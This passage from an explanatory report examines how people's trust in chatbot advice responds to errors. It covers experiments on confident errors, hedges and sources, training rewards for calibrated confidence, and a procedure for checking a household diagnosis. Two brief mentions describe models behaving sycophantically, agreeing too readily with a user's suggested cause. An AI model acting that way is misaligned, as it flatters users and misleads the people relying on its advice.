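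Some of the lost confidence was justified. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. It got about 6, so even the lower estimate was much too high. People were right to lower their expectations, but some then made the mistake of choosing a worse forecaster. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it err still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

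A forecasting model may be easier to abandon than a chatbot because it produces a number and can't explain or defend it. Participants also thought the model was worse than people at learning from mistakes, whereas a chatbot that apologises and offers a new diagnosis may seem to have learned. A chatbot user can also ask for a different answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), by the same three researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

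The preference for human forecasters may also have less to do with computers than the name "algorithm aversion" implies. Later work by Dietvorst and Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people will accept very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. A human forecaster whose results vary widely offers that chance.

### Five confident errors

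The forecasting models did not show confidence levels. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when an AI is wrong but appears confident. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers simulated the AI and based the questions on fictional premises so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

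In the comparison group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right throughout. Another group saw ten questions like this, then five in a row that the AI got wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more on which its confidence was a good guide again. Bets averaged about 7 cents in the comparison group and 5 cents in the group that saw the confident errors.

| Confident errors in a row | Change in bets after the errors | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
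|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets, but three or more reduced them, and they were still low more than 20 questions later. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, though by less.

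The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI's answers, because participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. A low bet means that a participant was unsure whether the answer was right or wrong. The errors therefore probably reduced people's trust in the AI's stated confidence more than their belief that it was usually right. In the plumbing case, the family would similarly pay less attention to the word "definitely".

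Whether users are wrong to stop trusting an assistant's confidence after seeing its errors depends on how well that confidence predicts accuracy. Apart from the planted errors, Dhuliawala and colleagues gave right answers a confidence of 45% to 85% and wrong ones 20% to 55%. Those ranges imply an AUC of about 0.96, far higher than for the stated confidence of language models in most calibration studies. Participants who stopped trusting this signal lost money, but a user who stops trusting a chatbot's tone after a few confident errors may lose nothing, because the tone may carry little information.

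In another version, the assistant made confident errors only on trivia questions or only on maths questions. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. People judged the two subjects somewhat separately, but more than half of the loss of trust carried over. If this applies to household advice, the wrong answer about the sink would also make the family somewhat warier of advice about the refrigerator.

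The experiment took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real tools in bursts, and that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

### What users report

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of how people respond to errors they meet in their own lives, which experiments can't show. The survey covered 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025, and used ChatGPT as its example of a language model. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

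Ryser and colleagues conclude that users recalibrated their trust rather than losing it, but about half reported losing some. The survey didn't measure the chatbot's accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone's trust moved closer to it. Only 68% of users said they had personally come across a hallucination, so some of those who reported no change had little to react to. Others had never trusted ChatGPT much, including one who wrote of having been "very skeptical from the beginning".

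Some of the reported losses of trust happened during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that after seeing it, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This person had presumably received wrong answers before without knowing it. The example showed them that ChatGPT makes such errors, but not whether any answer they had used was wrong.

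Many participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the answers completely when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on what the user plans to do with it, so this person was probably describing how much checking they would do.

Losing trust didn't always mean using ChatGPT less. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but used it as much as before, while another had gone back to ordinary web searches. When asked, 38% said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These figures may overstate how much people check, because some who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

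### Why the findings differ

Whether people saw the errors explains most of the conflict between these findings. Dietvorst and colleagues and Dhuliawala and colleagues told participants the right answer every time, and trust fell. Jones and colleagues found a similar fall when they did the same, but no adjustment when they withheld the answers, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. People who don't check will learn of an error only if something goes visibly wrong.

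In all three sets of experiments, feedback was also immediate and clear. The family waited weeks for the stains to return, and then had to rule out poor installation or residue from the old stains. In those weeks, they may have asked the chatbot twenty other questions and had no complaints about its answers. Such slow, ambiguous feedback probably reduces misplaced trust less than the feedback in the experiments did, though none of them varied the delay.

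Users outside the laboratory can also blame an error on how they asked the question. Laboratory participants had no reason to do this, because the experimenters wrote the questions. The family could reasonably say that they had never told the chatbot about their copper pipes. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, participants often left out important symptoms. If the family blame their own description, they may trust the chatbot as much as ever on the next question. This would be partly justified if they now describe problems more fully. It would be less justified if they always blame themselves, because then no error could count against the chatbot.

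In the experiments with feedback, people could easily tell which answers were wrong, but not why. In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's false statements about as likely to be honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7 on average) as the result of someone instructing it to mislead them (5.9). The cause matters for later questions because a chatbot that lacks knowledge of plumbing may still be good on refrigerators, while one instructed to promote a company's parts could be wrong about both.

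Whether people keep trusting an adviser also seems to depend on their alternatives. Participants in the forecasting studies could use their own forecasts, and those who were 95% confident in an answer could keep it. Both groups often abandoned a computer after seeing it make mistakes. Participants who were close to guessing had no better option, and they kept following the always-wrong adviser more often than chance would predict. Someone who knows nothing about refrigerators is in much the same position, unless they pay a repairer.

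People can rely on an adviser more or less than their stated trust suggests. In Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just chosen its answer. These ratings may slightly exaggerate the gap, because participants gave them after feedback on the fifth question, when some had seen another error. In the forecasting studies, people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly bet on the human, so they relied on the model less than their ratings implied.

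The level of risk may also explain such gaps. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of an AI aid for gig drivers, hypothesizes that someone can trust an AI tool in general but not act on its advice when a situation is especially uncertain.

### When continued use is reasonable

One wrong answer is weak evidence against a tool that is usually right. Suppose the family thinks the chatbot has a 90% chance of being good, meaning it gets 90% of household questions right, and a 10% chance of being poor, meaning it gets 60% right. They would expect it to be right about 87% of the time. A poor chatbot is four times as likely as a good one to give a wrong answer (40% versus 10%). The mistake about the sink therefore lowers the odds that the chatbot is good from 9:1 to 9:4, and its expected accuracy falls to about 81%.

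A loss of six points is small enough that someone answering a survey might well say their trust hadn't changed. But four errors in a row would cut the odds to 9 to 256 and the expected accuracy to about 61%, hardly better than for a chatbot that the family knew to be poor.

The size of the loss also depends on why the family trusted the chatbot. The 90% might rest on many answers they had checked, or only on answers that sounded right. If they had no real evidence about the chatbot, they might have started at even odds, and one error would then lower its expected accuracy from 75% to 66%. A family that had checked none of the earlier answers should therefore react more strongly to a first proven error than a family that had confirmed many correct answers.

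The calculation treats all household questions as equally hard. If the chatbot tends to fail when it can't inspect the problem, its success with recipes and letters shouldn't reassure the family much about the refrigerator, and its failure with the sink should worry them more. They might still trust it to explain how a condenser works but doubt that it can identify which part has failed.

A user who has little trust in an answer can still be justified in acting on it if doing so is cheap. Suppose a new fan costs $40 and a repairer charges $150 to find and fix the fault, whatever it is. If the family buys the fan first, they pay $40, plus $150 if the chatbot was wrong. At an accuracy of 61%, they would pay just under $100 on average. Buying the fan first is cheaper on average as long as the chatbot has more than about a 27% chance of being right. A free test that could rule out the fan would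 be better still. The calculation doesn't apply to a gas boiler or a spreading rash, where acting on a wrong diagnosis could do far more harm than wasting the price of a part.

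## What reduces misplaced trust

Several changes could have kept the family from buying the wrong part. The developer could have trained the chatbot to state a confidence that matched its accuracy. The reply could have begun with "I'm not sure". The screen could have shown sources, other possible causes or a warning, and the family could have asked for a test before spending any money. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these remedies. Most of the remedies have drawbacks, such as extra training, longer answers or less reliance on answers that were right.

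### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out, this pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Penalties for wrong guesses would encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure. Damani and colleagues instead have the model state a confidence with every answer, and they score both:

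reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 or 0, and the squared part is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 95%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. If it states 60%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. For any true probability p and stated confidence q:

average penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

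If a model is penalized by the square of the gap between its stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if the diagnosis is right, 0 if it is wrong), its average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true probability that the diagnosis is right. Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty. If the gap were not squared, the model would do best by stating 100% for a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right. Its average penalty would be 0.40, compared with 0.41 for stating 95% and 0.48 for stating 60%.

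If training only penalized inaccurate confidence, a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Rewarding correct answers as well removes this loophole. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is the square of the probability that the answer is right, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

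They also show that some other well-known penalties would not work in the same formula. A logarithmic penalty also makes the true probability the best number to state, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With that penalty, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer would.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 (7B) on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed, as the chatbot did when the family asked about the sink. The table compares the base model with versions trained on the two rewards. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets, on subjects such as trivia, science and maths.

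| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, plus confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Scoring the model's confidence lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and nearly eliminated its calibration error. It did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always reported 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. Much of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall. On the other question sets, calibration error remained large, at 0.21.

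The trained model also wrote longer replies because it analysed its uncertainty before giving a number. Its replies on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 92 for the model trained only on whether its answers were right. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its replies shrank to 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09.

The same instructions to reason about uncertainty helped little without the training. In the model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong, they reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. If other models respond similarly, a homeowner who adds "think about how sure you are" to a question should expect little improvement.

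### Confidence values that cluster at the top

A reward can only teach a model about confidence values that the model sometimes states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from each of three open models. Nearly all the stated confidences were one of a few high values, for both right and wrong answers, and fewer than 5% were below 50%.

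Training pushes a model towards stating a particular confidence level with a strength equal to the share of replies that state it, multiplied by how much better than average those replies score. Suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 replies and 60% in the other one. Stating 60% scores much better, but the push towards it is only about 0.001. If the model had stated each level half the time, the push would have been about 0.03, or 25 times as strong.

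Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training before the training with rewards begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers calculate how often it was right. They then replace the confidence stated in each reply with a target halfway between that success rate and the reply's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies were right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target still matches the 60% success rate.

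Many questions were so easy or so hard that the model got every attempt right or every attempt wrong, so 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore chose equal numbers of replies for each target, so that the model would practise stating the full range of confidence levels. It learned to state its confidence from all the chosen replies, but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, to avoid copying its own mistakes.

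Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 (8B) on maths and tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. Damani and colleagues designed the confidence reward in the table.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other | AUC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
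| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Confidence reward only | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then confidence reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Adding CalibSFT improved the average calibration error, Brier score and AUC for all five reward methods the researchers tested, on both groups of benchmarks. Used alone, CalibSFT made the model less overconfident, but outside maths it also made the model worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

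The clustering may be less of an obstacle than the theory implies. Wang and colleagues saw no rise in AUC during training with the confidence reward alone, but in their benchmark results that training raised the AUC on maths from 0.72 to 0.82. Even with CalibSFT, all five methods still had a calibration error of 0.17 to 0.19 outside maths. The error there fell least, from 0.24 to 0.20, when the model gave its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", which is closer than a percentage to how chatbots usually talk.

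Both kinds of training need thousands of questions with answers that a computer can check. Maths problems have such answers, but the cause of a stained sink can't be checked until somebody tests the water, and few such results reach a developer. Household diagnosis would therefore probably depend on how well training on other subjects carries over, and gains were smaller when it had to. Both teams used open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and neither tested whether users made better decisions with the improved numbers.

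Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should go further and train models on groups of related answers, because some faults can't be seen in a single reply. For example, developers could reward a chatbot for giving the same diagnosis whether or not the user has said which cause they suspect. The confidence reward already partly corrects one such fault, in which a model's confidence in competing answers adds up to more than 100% even though only one can be right. With the reward, the total was about 100% on HotpotQA but still too high on less familiar questions. Pres and colleagues propose a framework rather than a tested solution, and they cite an experiment in which training for consistency made sycophancy worse.

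### "I'm not sure, but"

A well-calibrated model still has to express its uncertainty in a way that people act on. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right.

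One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
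|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. None of the groups with AI did better than the group without it, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. An estimated 92.9% of the people without AI searched the web, compared with 19.1% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

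Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but their results within each group suggest something more complicated. The table shows how often participants answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether that answer was hedged.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
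| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

In this breakdown, the general hedge ("it's not clear") made more difference than the first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") to the answer it was attached to. On wrong answers without a hedge, people in the first-person group did better than people who never saw hedges (43.6% compared with 33.0%). Perhaps the first-person hedge made people warier of the whole system, while the general one made them warier of a particular answer. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of the groups.

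### When hedging does more harm than good

If every answer carries a hedge, users can't use it to decide which answers to check. A hedge on a right answer can also lead someone to reject that answer. In the experiment, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for a better AI, randomly placed first-person hedges would reduce people's accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold would be about 57%.

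A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would need to place its hedges much more carefully. Its rate of first-person hedging would have to be at least three times as high in wrong answers as in right ones, or about seven times as high for general hedges. These figures are rough and leave out the wariness that may spread to other answers. They do show why hedging and calibration need to improve together, since only teaching a fairly accurate chatbot to say "I'm not sure" more often could leave its users worse off.

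Participants in the experiment had to choose yes or no, so rejecting a right answer meant giving a wrong one. A homeowner who doubts a correct diagnosis can test it, and then the hedge leads only to an extra test. In the group with first-person hedges, people searched the web more often when an answer carried one (34.1% of the time, compared with 23.0%). The hedges had no clear effect on whether they clicked the links supplied with the answer.

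A hedge also works only if people take it as information about the answer. When asked why the system sometimes expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges gave reasons such as missing or conflicting information. A few thought the hedges were meant to limit liability or make the system seem human. People who read "I'm not sure" as a legal formality have little reason to check the answer.

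### Sources that few people open

If a chatbot shows its sources, people could read them and find the error, or become suspicious when there is no good source. Sources could also do harm if people take a list of links as proof and never open them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one answer from a fictional model that was right half the time. The answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

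| What the answer included | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but even with sources and no explanation, people gave the wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time when the AI was wrong.

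The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. At 50% accuracy, sources alone gave the best results. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, compared with 69% with sources alone. The two formats would do equally well at about 57% accuracy. Removing explanations from an accurate chatbot would therefore cause more errors than it prevented.

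The links had a limited effect partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Nearly two-thirds of their answers in these cases were still wrong, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

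Sources also made people more confident, including when the AI was wrong. On those questions, links raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when the AI gave no explanation. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1% with links, and to 25.6% with both links and an explanation. A follow-up question might have brought up a relevant detail, such as the homeowner's copper pipes.

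A good source can also support a bad diagnosis. The chatbot could have linked to a health department page confirming that copper leaves blue-green stains, and the family could have read it carefully and still bought the fitting. They needed a source that compared the possible origins of the copper, or a measurement from their own taps.

Kim and colleagues found that people were somewhat less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, the AI wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 69.7% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time if it didn't. Only three questions had such contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the questions. The researchers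 suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but many wrong diagnoses, including the one about the well fitting, contain none.

### Answering first, listing causes and adding warnings

An interface could require users to give their own answer before it shows the chatbot's. They would then notice any disagreement and might think about the reasons for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report in the title of their paper that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce overreliance.

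Committing to an answer first does not reliably protect people from a persuasive chatbot. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the participants committed to an answer before they talked to the adviser, and many still gave up correct answers they had felt almost sure of. The experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so committing may still have helped. It probably helps less when people have no opinion to commit to. A family that knows nothing about copper could only guess, but they could write down what they have noticed about the stains.

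Listing several possible causes addresses another weakness, which is that readers often don't notice when an explanation leaves something out. If the family had seen "corroding house pipes" beside "corroding fitting", they would have known they had to decide between them. They would also have had another cause to consider when the fitting turned out to be sound.

But a list of possible causes may not improve the decision by itself. In the Oxford trial, people's final choices were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions. Each cause should therefore come with an observation or test that would count for or against it.

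Warnings are the easiest of these measures to add. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings made people copy an AI's errors less but didn't stop the copying. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes", like a hedge on every answer, may lower trust that is too high overall, but it doesn't help users choose between two diagnoses. A warning about a particular kind of question could be more useful, for example that the chatbot can't identify the source of a metal from the colour of a stain.

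### A procedure for a household fault

Users can take the following steps without waiting for developers to change the chatbot. The steps draw on the experimental findings and on ordinary reasoning about tests and costs. The evidence for most of them is indirect, because it comes from medical scenarios, quizzes and experiments on models rather than from household repairs.

1. **Describe the fault fully before asking about it.** For the sink, the description should include what the pipes are made of, which taps leave stains, whether the stains are worse after the water has stood overnight, and what has changed recently. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important details, so a fuller description is a sensible precaution, but the trial didn't test whether a checklist would have improved the diagnoses.

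2. **Ask for several causes, with a rough probability for each.** The user can also ask what further information would change the ranking. If the causes exclude one another and their probabilities add up to much more than 100%, the numbers are unreliable. A sensible total doesn't make them right, since a chatbot can divide 100% among the wrong causes. This step is an inference from the research on omissions and on models' confidence in competing answers.

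3. **Ask which test would separate the causes.** For the sink, that is the comparison of first-draw and flushed water, whereas another photograph of the stain would look the same in either case. The reason for this step is the arithmetic of likelihood ratios. The chatbot may propose a bad test, so it is worth checking the suggestion against a page from a health department, a university or the manufacturer.

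4. **Run the cheapest useful test before buying parts.** Suppose a new fitting costs $200, a laboratory test costs $50, and the diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right. Buying the fitting first wastes $200 in 60% of cases, or $120 on average, so the test is worth its price. For a $40 refrigerator fan and a diagnosis with a 61% chance of being right, the average waste is only about $16, and a $50 test would cost more than it saved. This calculation assumes that the test settles the matter and that a wrong repair costs only money. If the fault involves gas, mains electricity, lead or a spreading rash, the user should get a professional or a proper test regardless.

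5. **Give the result to the chatbot in a new conversation.** The family should paste in the laboratory's figures without mentioning the first diagnosis. If they want an opinion on a particular cause, they can present it as their own suggestion or a neighbour's, because models tend to be more confident in answers that appear as their own. Experiments on models support this change of presentation, although a sycophantic model might then agree too readily. A neutral question such as "what would explain these figures?" avoids both problems.

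6. **Write down the diagnosis and what would show it to be wrong, then record the outcome.** Before replacing the fitting, the family could note that the stains should not return within six weeks of a thorough scrub. They should avoid changing anything else in that time, such as how long they run the tap, or they won't know what made the difference. The feedback experiments support this step indirectly, since people's reliance followed an adviser's record when they learned the right answers, and otherwise hardly changed.

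Users can reduce misplaced trust by keeping a separate record of a chatbot's accuracy for each kind of question, so that forty good recipes don't count as evidence about its plumbing advice. A short record is still only a rough guide. If a chatbot has correctly diagnosed 7 out of 10 household faults, its true accuracy on such faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.
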